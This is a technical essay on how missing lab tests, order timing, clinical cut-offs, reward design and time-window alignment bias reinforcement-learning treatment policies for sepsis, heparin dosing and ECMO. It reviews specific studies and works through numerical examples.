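Suppose the table shows a lactate of 1.8 for two patients. A doctor ordered the first patient's test an hour ago because the patient had become confused. The second patient's result dates from yesterday morning, and nobody has seen a reason to repeat the test. A policy that reads only the current window receives the same number for both, with no information about the age of the results or the doctor's concern for the first patient.

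Copying also distorts the apparent effects of treatment. A patient has a lactate of 4.0 at 8 a.m., receives fluids before noon, and has a lactate of 1.6 at the next test, at 8 p.m. The four windows contain 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 1.6. The lactate may have fallen steadily after the fluids, but a model that compares each window with the next attributes the whole fall to whatever the patient received between 4 and 8 p.m. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that filling gaps can create artificial trajectories like this one and remove the information that the gaps carried about clinical attention.

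There are gentler ways to fill a gap. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, trained a sepsis policy in which old values fade. In simplified form, for one variable, their model replaces a missing measurement at time $u$ with

$$\hat y_u = \xi_u\, y_{u'} + (1-\xi_u)\,\mu, \qquad \xi_u = e^{-\max(0,\; w\delta_u + b)},$$

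where $y_{u'}$ is the last measured value, $\mu$ is the variable's average, $\delta_u$ is the time since the last measurement, and the algorithm learns $w$ and $b$ from the data. If the last lactate was 4.0, the average is 2.0 and $\xi_u$ has dropped to 0.5, the model uses 3.0. It also receives the number of measurements so far and the share of missing values as inputs in their own right.

Filling in a missing test result rarely removes the doctor's decision from the data. Shahin and colleagues prove that filled-in values carry no information about who had the test only if they have exactly the same distribution as the measured ones. For lactate, this would mean giving patients who looked well the same distribution of values as patients who worried their doctors. An analyst also can't work out from a single database how much of a test's predictive power comes from the result and how much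 from the order, because the untested patients' results are unknown. In one small example, two populations have identical recorded data, but the blood level and the order together carry 0.247 bits of information about the outcome in one population and 0.556 bits in the other.

### Predicting survival from the time of an order

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) is the largest study of how much test orders alone can predict. It covered 272 types of laboratory test and all 669,452 eligible patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in one year. For each test, Agniel and colleagues checked whether patients who had it, whatever the result, were more or less likely to be alive three years later, given their age, sex and race. They found an association for 233 of the 272 tests, or 86 per cent. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211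 of these, and more likely to survive for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others that doctors order at routine check-ups.

They then compared how well results and order times predicted survival in patients who had taken the same test twice. One model received the test values and any flag for an abnormally high or low result. Another received the hour and weekday of each order and the time between the two orders. For 174 tests, at least one set of inputs improved on age, sex and race alone. For 118 of these (68 per cent), the order times predicted survival better than the results did.

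Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who seem well, so the time of a test can indicate how ill a patient is. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count from a 4 a.m. test, 85.4 per cent were alive after three years. Survival was higher among patients with abnormal counts from a 4 p.m. test, at 93.0 per cent for low counts and 91.4 per cent for high ones.

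Agniel and colleagues used deliberately simple models, each with one type of test, so a fuller description of the patient might make the order times less useful. The cohort also mixed outpatients with inpatients, and the hour of a test partly reveals which group a patient belonged to. Adjusting for this explained only part of the association for white cell counts. Some blood values also have a real daily rhythm. For sepsis, the individual tests matter more than the overall figure. Test results predicted survival better than order times for lactate and arterial oxygen, among others, but order times did better for creatinine, bilirubin and platelets.

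In intensive care, measurement patterns seem to add little to a good set of clinical values. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, predicted death within the next 12 hours for 23,426 patients in MIMIC-III. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who did not, where 0.5 is chance. A model given only how often staff had measured each variable and for how many hours vital signs were missing reached 0.76. A model with the clinical values reached 0.85, and one with both reached 0.86.

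The same study found that measurement patterns differ between groups of patients for reasons other than severity. After adjustment for severity scores and other characteristics, White patients averaged 11.7 temperature readings in their first 24 hours and Black patients averaged 9.7. A policy whose state includes the number of readings could give Black and White patients different doses even if they were equally ill.

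Test orders are more informative on general wards, where staff measure less. In *Preserving Informative Presence*, Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) studied an early-warning score for unplanned ICU transfer, cardiac arrest or death at a Korean hospital. Several of them work for the company that makes the score. Lactate was missing for over 80 per cent of patients who had none of these events, but for only 7 per cent of those who had one. A model that used age and five vital signs had an AUC of 0.831. Adding whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results, raised it to 0.849.

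The pattern also appears over years of ordinary care. *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026) followed 297,861 participants in a large American research programme. Albumin measurements were missing for 32 per cent of those who later developed functional impairment and 51 per cent of those who did not. The study calls measurement frequency "a confounder rather than a neutral feature".

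### Untested counts as normal

The Korean score fills in a missing test result with the patient's last value, or with a normal value if the patient has never had the test. When Sim and colleagues replaced these normal values with random ones close to the average of the measured results, the AUC fell from 0.918 to 0.883. It fell even though they drew the replacements separately for patients who later had an event and patients who did not, which should have helped. The normal values probably worked well because doctors had mostly skipped the test in patients who looked healthy. The AUC may also have fallen simply because the software handled unfamiliar values poorly.

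The same assumption is common in calculations of SOFA, an organ-failure score that gives up to four points for each of six organ systems. The public code that many researchers use to compute SOFA from MIMIC gives zero points, the score for a normal organ, when there is no measurement. A patient with an unmeasured bilirubin of 3 mg/dL therefore gets no points for the liver. When a doctor orders the test, the score rises by two and the patient can move to a sicker state, although the liver has not changed. In a transition model built from such records, the order appears as a deterioration and makes the preceding treatment look worse.

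### Heparin doses and missing liver tests

In what they believed was the first such test, Fleming and colleagues examined whether a treatment policy improves when the algorithm knows which values were missing. Their data covered 8,983 ICU patients who received heparin, which prevents blood clots, between 2012 and 2018. Too much heparin causes bleeding and too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, so doctors use two clotting tests, aPTT and anti-Xa, to adjust the dose. The target for aPTT is 40 to 80 seconds. The dataset has one row for each time a doctor ordered both tests together.

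The researchers first examined whether aPTT was steadier when doctors had left out some other test. For each row they calculated the change from the previous aPTT to the next one,

$$X_t = |\text{aPTT}_{t+1} - \text{aPTT}_{t-1}|,$$

and compared rows with and without each of 13 other laboratory tests. For six of these, the change was significantly smaller when the test was missing. The median was 32.7 seconds without a bilirubin test and 36.2 with one. For prothrombin time, another clotting test, it was 27.1 against 35.4.

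Three of the six are liver tests, and liver disease is known to disturb aPTT. This fits the idea that doctors skip these tests in stable patients. But the six findings are not independent, since the INR is calculated from prothrombin time and has identical figures. The patients were also hardly stable in absolute terms, because even a change of 27 seconds is more than half the width of the target range.

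The researchers added an indicator to the policy's state for each variable, equal to 1 if the value had been missing and 0 if not. They learned policies with and without the indicators and evaluated them on held-out patients, repeating this over five splits of the data. The reward was −1 for every row, to discourage long ICU stays, with a further penalty for clotting values outside the target range.

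| Indicators available to | Importance sampling | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither policy nor evaluator | −0.547 ± 0.074 | −2.159 ± 0.236 |
| Evaluator only | −0.538 ± 0.076 | −2.155 ± 0.246 |
| Both | −0.504 ± 0.086 | −2.049 ± 0.253 |

Higher values are better, and the ranges are one standard deviation across the splits. The clinicians' average was −7.656. Two other versions of importance sampling ranked the three rows in the same order, but Fleming and colleagues report that none of the differences was significant.

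The estimate rises from the top row to the middle row even though the policy, and therefore the doses patients would receive, stays the same. The only difference is the evaluator's estimate of how likely doctors were to choose each dose, which changes the importance weights. The new weights may well be more accurate if doctors did take missing tests into account, but about a fifth of the improvement from −0.547 to −0.504 does not come from better dosing.

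A bigger problem with the scale is that all three ordinary estimates are above −1, the highest score any course of treatment can get, since every row subtracts at least one point. When few patients match the new policy, near-zero weights pull the ordinary estimates towards zero. The weighted estimates avoid this, but their standard deviation is more than twice the gain.

The reward also depends on how often doctors order tests. The data has a row only where a doctor ordered both clotting tests, so a patient tested every 6 hours loses points for length of stay twice as fast as one tested every 12. A penalty meant to discourage long ICU stays therefore, in effect, discourages testing.

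### A sepsis alarm that lags behind the doctors

The Epic sepsis model predicts sepsis but does not recommend treatment, so it is not a policy. It is part of the record software sold by Epic, a large American supplier, and calculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes. Such an alarm is useful only if it comes before doctors have noticed the problem.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the Epic Sepsis Model's predictions for 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. Based on the highest risk estimate from each stay, the AUC was 0.87 with all predictions up to discharge, but 0.62 with only those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, staff had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test by the time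 the patient met the criteria. With only predictions from before the first such order, the AUC was 0.47, no better than chance.

Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suggested in the University of Michigan news release *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". A spokesperson for Epic told the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and found that it improved patients' outcomes.

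Suspicion probably explains only part of the fall. Predicting earlier is harder for any model because there is less data. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15, so perhaps the extra 0.06 comes from relying on orders. Using the highest estimate from each stay may also exaggerate the fall. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours. If the analysis included predictions from the whole stay for patients without sepsis, they had many more chances to get a high score.

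The finding applies only partly to treatment policies. An alarm is of little use once a doctor has recognised sepsis, but decisions about fluids and vasopressors mostly begin at that point, so using the doctor's suspicion to choose doses isn't necessarily reward hacking.

### Signal or shortcut?

Agniel and colleagues object to treating ordering patterns as noise. A physician's decision to order a test at 4 a.m. reflects experience, intuition and examination findings, most of which appear nowhere else in the database. A doctor taking over the patient would want to know that the test was ordered at that hour, so withholding this information from a policy seems perverse.

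Liang and colleagues built their sepsis policy on this principle. Fitted Q-evaluation, with survival scored as +1 and death as −1, estimated the policy's value at 0.679 in MIMIC-III, against 0.528 for the clinicians. In eICU, which covers many hospitals, the gap was smaller (0.604 against 0.534). These comparisons don't isolate the contribution of missingness, since the policy also used clinical notes and a more elaborate model of the patient.

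The objection is that missingness is a shortcut, because test orders reflect the habits of particular doctors as well as the condition of their patients. *Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments* notes that ordering decisions vary significantly between providers and settings. Agniel and colleagues themselves warn that a model built on order times might be useful only at the two hospitals in their study, and would need updating as practice changed.

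I think both sides have the correlation right, and the disagreement turns on whether using the policy changes who gets tested.

Suppose 100 patients have the same recorded vital signs, and 20 of them are in early shock. Doctors at the bedside order a lactate test for 16 of those 20 and for 8 of the other 80. A policy that ignores the results and treats every tested patient and no one else reaches 16 of the 20 who need treatment. It keeps working as long as doctors order tests in the same way.

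If the staff come to rely on the policy and order the test for only 4 of the 20 patients in shock and 2 of the others, the policy leaves 16 patients in shock untreated. If the hospital instead tests everyone on admission, the policy treats all 100 patients, including 80 who don't need treatment. The patients are equally ill in all three cases.

A treatment can also change testing directly. Hospital protocols often require a repeat clotting test some hours after a change in heparin dose. A policy that changes the dose less often would therefore leave more patients without recent tests. If untested patients did well in the old records, because their doctors had judged them stable, the algorithm could overestimate the value of leaving a dose alone. The same mechanism favoured drug B in the earlier example, but here it works through the patient state.

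Off-policy evaluation does not normally detect this, because it takes the old testing habits for granted. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* makes the assumption explicit. Let $O_t$ be 1 if staff recorded the reward at step $t$ and 0 if not. The method takes the probabilities

$$P(S_{t+1}, O_t \mid S_t, A_t)$$

from the clinicians' data and uses them unchanged for the new policy. The staff must therefore go on recording results exactly as they did before, given the patient's state and treatment. Liang and colleagues likewise point out that the observations in a stored record cannot respond to a new policy's actions. Their estimate of 0.679 is therefore for a hospital where the policy chooses the doses and the staff keep their old testing habits.

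The problem changes when the policy orders the tests itself. Aguiar, Mofid and Nam (2020), in *Exploring Optimal Control With Observations at a Cost*, studied this in Mountain Car, a standard toy problem in which a program learns to drive a car up a hill. They deducted 8 points when the program observed the car's position or speed, and otherwise gave it the last observed value. The program learned faster and more reliably when they also gave it the age of each value in steps. Replacing the old values with predictions from a learned model of the car improved learning further.

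In Mountain Car, the counters help only because an old value is less reliable than a new one, which is true whoever orders the tests. They can't reflect a doctor's suspicion, because no doctor decides what to measure. In hospital data, the hours since the last lactate test reflect both the age of the result and the doctor's level of concern. When ordering habits change, the hours still measure the result's age but no longer indicate concern in the same way.

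Records from a period when testing habits changed for outside reasons can help show whether a policy is responding to testing patterns or to patients' physiology. Shahin and colleagues suggest using randomized changes in test ordering, or guidelines that hospitals introduce in stages. If one ICU starts testing lactate every six hours while a similar unit carries on as before, researchers can compare how the policy's recommendations change in each. If they change only in the first unit, with no matching change in its patients, that would point to the testing schedule as the cause.

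## Cut-offs in charts and in rewards

Hospital cut-offs, like testing schedules, can change a policy's recommendations without any change in the patients. Doctors consider dialysis above a certain creatinine level, an alarm sounds below a certain blood pressure, and a patient meets the definition of sepsis at a certain score. Each of these cut-offs affects the records, and researchers add more when they reward a policy for keeping a measurement within a range.

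### How a cut-off gets into the data

Some cut-offs come from devices. A pulse oximeter, the finger clip that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying, stops at 100%, so a patient on just enough oxygen and one on far too much can have the same reading. Many bedside glucose meters show only "HI" above a fixed limit, which someone later has to turn into a number. Researchers add other cut-offs. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) clipped values outside clinically plausible ranges before training the sepsis policy in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*.

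Alarm limits affect which readings reach the chart. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever mean arterial pressure falls below 65 mmHg, and the nurse charts a reading each time. If a patient's pressure swings between 60 and 70, the chart will contain mostly low readings, and the charted average for that time window will be lower than the true average.

Diagnostic definitions set the hour at which an illness is counted as beginning. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in one Massachusetts health system. Under Sepsis-3, the usual research definition, 2.9 per cent of visits involved sepsis, and the median time from arrival to onset was 4.1 hours. The figures were 1.2 per cent and 5.8 hours under a definition for hospital quality reporting, and 2.0 per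 cent and 1.7 hours under one for public health surveillance, although the medians describe partly different patients.

Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and a rise of two points in the SOFA organ-failure score, but it doesn't specify which of the two marks the onset. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, dated onset by the rise, by the suspicion, and by whichever came earlier. The number of eligible sepsis admissions in MIMIC-III ranged from 867 to 2,178, depending on the definition of onset. The best of three prediction models under one definition had a lower AUC (0.829) than the worst under another (0.844). Much of the difference came from excluding patients whose sepsis began within four hours of entering the ICU, because which patients this removed depended on how onset was defined.

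Changing these cut-offs does not necessarily select sicker patients. *Robustness of sepsis-3 criteria in critically ill patients* reports that small changes in timing and organ-failure criteria changed the share of infected patients counted as having sepsis on admission from 68 to 96 per cent. Hospital mortality among those counted stayed at 27 or 28 per cent.

A test order can be enough to change the recorded onset of sepsis, which changes the starting states and treatments a policy learns from. The bilirubin order in the earlier example added two points to the SOFA score, the rise Sepsis-3 requires. In a patient with a suspected infection, such an order can therefore make the record meet the definition of sepsis.

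### Round numbers and the risk of death

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) assume that biological risk rises smoothly as a measurement gets worse. If the observed risk of death jumps or reverses at a round number, the likely reason is that doctors use that number as a threshold for starting treatment.

An invented example shows how they infer excess risk from such a pattern. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose mortality is 4 per cent for every mg/dL of creatinine without treatment, and 10 per cent at any level with it. Treatment then helps everyone above 2.5 mg/dL. If doctors wait until 3.5 mg/dL to treat, observed mortality rises to 14 per cent just below that threshold and then drops to 10. Patients between 2.5 and 3.5 have an excess mortality of up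 to 4 percentage points, or 2 on average if they are spread evenly. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, mortality falls gradually and the curve shows a hump instead of a sudden drop.

Lengerich and colleagues looked for these shapes in real data by fitting models that add together a separate risk curve for each variable. They tested for a jump by checking whether the curve fitted the recorded deaths better with the jump or with a straight line in its place. They also searched for points where a curve changed direction.

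In MIMIC-IV, the risk of death peaked at a creatinine of about 3.5 mg/dL and then fell, while the use of continuous dialysis rose. Both SOFA and APACHE II, another severity score, have a cut-off at 3.5. For blood sodium, risk began to fall at 150 mEq/L in all three versions of MIMIC the researchers examined. Patients above 155 had a lower estimated risk than patients at 145, the upper end of the healthy range. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes at the high levels. Some artefacts, including jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60, faded over the decades the databases cover, but the jump at age 80 remained.

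A sharp step in risk is fairly good evidence that care changes at the cut-off, because patients just below and just above it are otherwise similar. The size of the excess risk is harder to establish, since real data do not show where the treated and untreated curves cross. A gradual fall in risk also has other explanations. For example, people on long-term dialysis live with high creatinine and may be less acutely ill than someone whose kidneys have just failed.

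One of the paper's examples fits its account poorly. In pneumonia patients from 1989, risk jumped as systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mmHg. If doctors had started an effective treatment at that threshold, the risk should have dropped. In the paper's simplified model, an upward jump would mean that doctors treated too early, which seems unlikely at such a low pressure.

A learning algorithm can easily treat these patterns as physiology. The usual sepsis policy chooses fluids and vasopressors but not dialysis. In the invented example, mortality is 13.6 per cent at a creatinine of 3.4 and 10 per cent at 3.6. If the data contain no record of dialysis, the algorithm will treat 3.6 as safer and may then favour doses that let creatinine rise. Lengerich and colleagues warn of this danger, including that a system might withhold treatment to keep creatinine high.

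The prediction of lower mortality is correct as long as doctors keep starting dialysis at 3.5. But the policy would be harming the kidneys to obtain a treatment that doctors could have started sooner, and the benefit would vanish if the hospital changed its rule. Crossing 3.5 changes the patient's treatment, so it is not strictly a record boundary, but it looks like one in a table that omits dialysis.

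All of this evidence comes from risk models. Lengerich and colleagues did not train a treatment policy, and no published study appears to have shown a learned policy exploiting a treatment or charting threshold itself.

### Rewards for staying within a range

Researchers can also build the cut-off into the reward. *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026), a paper on using language models to write reward functions for intensive care, gives the example of a policy that earns +1 whenever mean blood pressure is between 70 and 80 mmHg. It warns that this reward "will likely cause reward hacking".

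Under this rule, the policy earns a point an hour for raising a patient's pressure from 69 to 71, which hardly helps the patient, but nothing for raising it from 45 to 69, which may save a life. The rule also gives more points for slow recoveries. The policy earns 20 points if a patient stays at 75 on norepinephrine for 20 hours, but only 4 if a patient needs the drug for 4 hours and then maintains a pressure of 85 without it.

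Near a cut-off, the reward depends as much on which reading the nurse records as on the patient's condition. If the cut-off is 70, a patient whose blood pressure is steady at about 70 will sometimes read 69 and sometimes 71, and the two readings earn different rewards.

The heparin reward in the previous section had the same form, and rewards based on SOFA contain many such steps. A rise in creatinine from 3.4 to 3.5 adds a SOFA point, although it doesn't reflect a sudden change in the kidneys. A policy rewarded for lowering SOFA therefore loses reward when creatinine reaches 3.5. A policy rewarded for survival in MIMIC-IV might gain from crossing that threshold, because the risk of death starts to fall there.

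*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for children on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The policy was trained on 78 patients and combines several kinds of cut-off. Doctors supplied target ranges, such as 35 to 45 mmHg for carbon dioxide in arterial blood. The penalty is zero inside the range and grows with distance outside it, so a small change in a reading near the edge changes the penalty only slightly.

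The brain-injury part of the reward does have a sharp step, because a neurological score of 8 or more counts as injury. The policy earns 5 points if the score falls from 8 to 7, but loses at least 5 if it falls from 20 to 9, a much larger improvement, because the child still counts as injured. It loses points again at each later assessment that finds an injury, so the total also depends on how often staff assess the child.

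The actions have cut-offs too. An hourly change in the machine's blood flow counts as an increase only if it exceeds 10 mL/kg/min. Three successive hourly increases of 9 mL/kg/min would appear in the data as "same", although the flow had risen by 27 mL/kg/min in total.

The algorithm's unrestricted policy had an estimated value of −0.18, against −4.32 for a policy that imitated the doctors. It disagreed with the doctors' recorded choices 68 per cent of the time. A version restricted to actions with enough support in the data had an estimated value of −3.04 and disagreed 20 per cent of the time. All three estimates use the same reward that was used in training, so a higher value could mean that the children would be healthier or only that more of their scores would fall on the right side of a cut-off.

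### Rewards for improvement

Xu and colleagues make the most direct claim that learned policies exploit rewards for stability. They compared several reward designs for sepsis treatment, mechanical ventilation and dialysis. They concluded that when the reward combined survival with bonuses for stable measurements, the policy learned to collect the bonuses by keeping patients in "a safe but non-improving state".

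That would be a clear case of reward hacking, but the evidence for it is indirect. Part of the evidence is a score that measures how well a reward agrees with efficient care, defined as improvement in the patient's measurements minus a penalty for the dose. Xu and colleagues computed this score from the doctors' recorded treatments before training any policy, so it doesn't show how a policy trained on that reward behaves.

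The rest of the evidence is the policies' low scores in weighted importance sampling. For ventilation, the combined-reward policy scored −24.3, against about −18.4 and −19.0 for two versions of the new method, medR. For dialysis, the combined-reward policy scored −35.6, while the two versions of medR scored −34.7 and −39.5, with wide and heavily overlapping confidence intervals. The study did not examine whether patients would remain stable without improving under any of these policies, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

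medR's remedy is to reward changes in the patient's condition. A potential function $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, higher for healthier ones, and the reward at each step is

$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1) - \Phi(s_t,t) - \lambda\, C(a_t),$$

where $C$ is a cost that rises with the dose and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Over a whole stay the intermediate potentials cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T,T) - \Phi(s_0,0) - \lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t C(a_t).$$

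Keeping a patient in a good state for longer therefore earns nothing extra. In the blood pressure example, suppose $\Phi$ is 1 between 70 and 80 and 0 elsewhere, both norepinephrine patients start below 70, and we ignore discounting and drug costs. The policy earns 1 point when either patient enters the range and nothing for the hours spent there, so the reward gives it no incentive to prolong treatment.

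The cut-off is still in the wrong place. The patient who recovers to 85 mmHg leaves the range and finishes with 0 points, while the patient still on norepinephrine finishes with 1. Raising a pressure from 45 to 69 still adds no points. A smoother potential makes the score change more gradually but keeps the same target. The paper's sample code for sepsis scores blood pressure on a bell curve centred on 75 mmHg, so a pressure of 75 scores 1 and a healthy pressure of 95 scores 0.54.

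Adding potential differences to an existing reward leaves the best policy unchanged, provided that the potential at the end is handled correctly. This guarantee offers little protection here, because medR does not add them to a reward for survival. Its whole reward is the potential differences and the drug cost, so an error in either one makes the goal wrong.

In the sample code, the potential never exceeds 1 and halves every 48 hours, to discourage long stays. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per hour, even a perfect final state after 72 hours adds only $0.99^{72} \times 0.5^{1.5} \approx 0.17$ to the total. The lowest dose of vasopressor subtracts 0.0625 an hour, so three hours of it at the start subtract about 0.19, more than the difference between the best and worst possible final states. A policy that fully optimized this reward over 72 hours would give almost no treatment. The study's training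 algorithm probably prevents this by keeping the policy close to what doctors did. Still, Xu and colleagues report lower doses under medR than under hand-made rewards, and count this as an advantage.

The same code brings the testing schedule into the reward. Xu and colleagues reasonably want old measurements to count for less, but a third of the sample potential is the average freshness of six measurements, where freshness is $e^{-\Delta t/6}$ after $\Delta t$ hours. If all six are six hours old and staff repeat them with identical results, the potential rises by about 0.21 before the time decay. This gain shrinks as the measurements age, so over a whole stay only their freshness at the end counts. medR also selects among candidate rewards partly by how strongly their totals correlate with recent measurement. For sepsis, that correlation was 0.57.

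### One algorithm, four rewards

Tan and colleagues tested how much the choice of reward matters by training the same algorithm with four rewards on 25,370 ICU stays from MIMIC-IV. One reward used only survival, another combined survival with SOFA and lactate, and a third combined survival with NEWS2, an early-warning score that divides vital signs into bands. In NEWS2, a systolic pressure of 90 adds 3 points and a pressure of 91 adds 2.

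The fourth reward came from discharge summaries. A language model rated each patient's course from 1 (a rapid and possibly avoidable death) to 5 (a good recovery). A neural network then learned to assign higher total rewards to courses with better ratings. Its totals correlated at 0.48 with the number of days in the first week that patients were alive and free of organ support, compared with 0.38 for survival alone, 0.30 for SOFA and lactate, and 0.22 for NEWS2. Unsurprisingly, survival alone correlated best with mortality.

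The researchers compared the policies by measuring how far each patient's actual doses were from those the policy recommended. For the policy based on discharge summaries, a gap one standard deviation larger was associated with about 60 per cent higher odds of death, similar to the results for the policies based on survival or on SOFA and lactate. It was also associated with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support, the strongest association among the policies.

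I give this last result little weight. Days on vasopressors don't count as free of organ support, and the policy based on discharge summaries favoured low doses. Patients who received a lot of vasopressor therefore had treatment that differed from the policy, and they lost support-free days by definition, whether or not the drug harmed them. Adjusting for severity at the start cannot remove this overlap or account for patients who deteriorated later. Tan and colleagues present all these results as associations, not effects of treatment.

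The comparison suggests that changing the reward changes the learned policy, and that rewards based on outcomes lead to more aggressive treatment. Tan and colleagues did not examine whether any policy changed its doses at a cut-off. Replacing scores with discharge summaries removes some numerical cut-offs from the reward, but it makes the reward depend on what doctors chose to write after they knew how the stay had ended.

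## Time windows that put effects before causes

Time windows, like discharge summaries, can add later information to a policy's training data, because a single window often combines measurements taken before and after a treatment.

Suppose a patient with septic shock has a mean arterial pressure of 75 mmHg at 08:30, which falls to 50 at 09:30. A doctor starts norepinephrine at 09:45, and the pressure is 80 at 10:30 and 82 at 11:30. The average for the window from 08:00 to 12:00 is

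$$\frac{75+50+80+82}{4} = 71.75,$$

or about 72 mmHg. In the setup that the AI Clinician made popular, the state and the treatment both come from the same four-hour window. The table therefore shows a doctor giving a vasopressor to a patient whose pressure was 72, comfortably above the target of 65. The emergency has disappeared from the data, and two of the four readings in the state already reflect the drug.

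### Look-ahead bias

Look-ahead bias means using information from after a decision as if it had been available beforehand. At 09:45 the doctor knows about the readings of 75 and 50, but the state in the table also includes the 80 and the 82, which did not exist yet.

The bias does most damage when a drug works in some patients and fails in others. Suppose 100 patients have the same fall in pressure to 50 and get norepinephrine at the same time. In 80 of them the pressure recovers to 80 and then 82, and 10 per cent of these patients die. In the other 20 it reaches only 52 and then 55, and 60 per cent die. Mortality among all 100 is 20 per cent. The two groups looked identical when the doctor chose the treatment, but their window averages are 72 and 58, so the algorithm assigns them to different states. Its table then links norepinephrine to a mortality of 10 per cent in the first state and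 60 per cent in the second.

The table might also include patients with steady pressures who received no vasopressor. If 12 per cent of those at 72 died and 30 per cent of those at 58, the algorithm will recommend norepinephrine at 72 and none at 58, almost the reverse of the guideline. It has learned to recommend the drug for patients in whom the drug has already worked and withhold it where it has already failed. An evaluation on the same table will support this advice, because patients whose treatment matched it died less often.

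In *Off by a beat*, Tang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that about 80 per cent of the studies they reviewed misaligned states and treatments. Correcting the alignment changed the recommended treatment in nearly half the states.

No hospital could use the misaligned policy as trained, because its input for a decision at 09:45 includes a reading from 11:30. That is a better reason to correct the error than the change in advice, which does not show that the old advice was harmful. In the study by Gottesman and colleagues, rerunning the clustering was enough to change about three quarters of the recommendations.

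### Moving the treatment by one window

The remedy is to shift the data by one step, pairing the state from one window with the treatment from the next. The readings taken during that treatment window become the next state. For the patient above, the state would come from 04:00 to 08:00, and both the treatment and the next state would come from 08:00 to 12:00.

Suppose the pressure averaged 75 in the window before 08:00 and 81 in the window after 12:00. The drug's apparent effect then depends on the alignment:

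| Source of the numbers | Pressure before the drug | Pressure after the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside readings | 50 | 80 |
| State and treatment from the same window | 72 | 81 |
| State from the window before the treatment | 75 | 72 |

The shift removes the look-ahead bias because every reading in the state now comes from before 08:00. But in the table, a stable patient now receives norepinephrine and then has a slight drop in pressure. The fall to 50 prompted the treatment but now appears to be part of its result. If the fall had come at 11:30 and the drug at 11:45, the window would contain 75, 75, 75 and 50, and the pressure would seem to drop by 6 mmHg after the drug.

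Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) call this causal inversion in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. The algorithm has less information than the doctor had. Most patients who look stable at 08:00 and receive norepinephrine before noon deteriorated in between, so they will die more often than stable patients who did not need it. Because the algorithm cannot see that deterioration, it can only attribute the difference in deaths to the drug.

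Look-ahead bias seems the worse of the two errors, because a hospital could at least run the shifted policy. At 08:00 the computer has all the data that the state requires, but those data would show a stable patient, so the policy would recommend no vasopressor. Its next recommendation would come at 12:00, two and a half hours after the patient's blood pressure fell.

The position of the window edge also matters. If this patient's windows ran from 05:40 to 09:40 and from 09:40 to 13:40, the shifted table would show a pressure of about 69 before the drug and 81 after it, which is at least the right order, though the patient and the treatment are the same. Researchers usually count the windows from the estimated onset of sepsis, so an order for antibiotics or a culture placed 100 minutes earlier or later can determine whether norepinephrine seems to raise or lower this patient's blood pressure.

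The treatment column has a similar weakness. Most sepsis studies record the highest vasopressor dose in each four-hour window, so a drug that a nurse stopped after ten minutes counts for all four hours. A patient can therefore appear to leave the ICU while still on the drug.

### What an average leaves out

Placing the treatment at the correct time does not solve the problem if the readings are averages. Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, showed this with a simulated spring that moves under random disturbances. At each moment a program may push the spring, and it pushes more often when recent readings are low. To imitate irregular hospital measurements, the researchers kept each reading with probability one in five. They then averaged the readings over windows of 10, 20 or 25 time steps, but kept the exact time of every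 push.

They then estimated the effect of a push from the averaged data. To make the task easier, they supplied the true value of everything else in the model. With windows of 20 and 25 steps, and pushes that depended strongly on the readings, the estimate for one of the two effects had the wrong sign. A model that used each reading at its actual time gave accurate estimates throughout. All the window-based models also gave accurate estimates when the pushes did not depend on the readings.

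Confounding explains this result, because low readings make a push more likely and also predict what the spring will do next, but the average no longer shows which readings were low or when. In hospital data, confounding usually arises because a doctor acted on an impression that nobody wrote down. Here the original data contained the missing information, and the researcher removed it by averaging. A spring is much simpler than a patient, so the simulation cannot show how large the error is in sepsis records. But a window of 20 to 25 steps contained four or five readings on average, about as many as a four-hour window with hourly charting.

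Collecting more patients would not repair the damage. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove this for a single decision. If the data merge several patient histories into one entry, they are sure to identify the new policy's value only if the importance-sampling ratio, computed from the full history $h$,

$$\frac{\pi_e(a\mid h)}{\pi_b(a\mid h)}$$

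is the same for every history in that entry.

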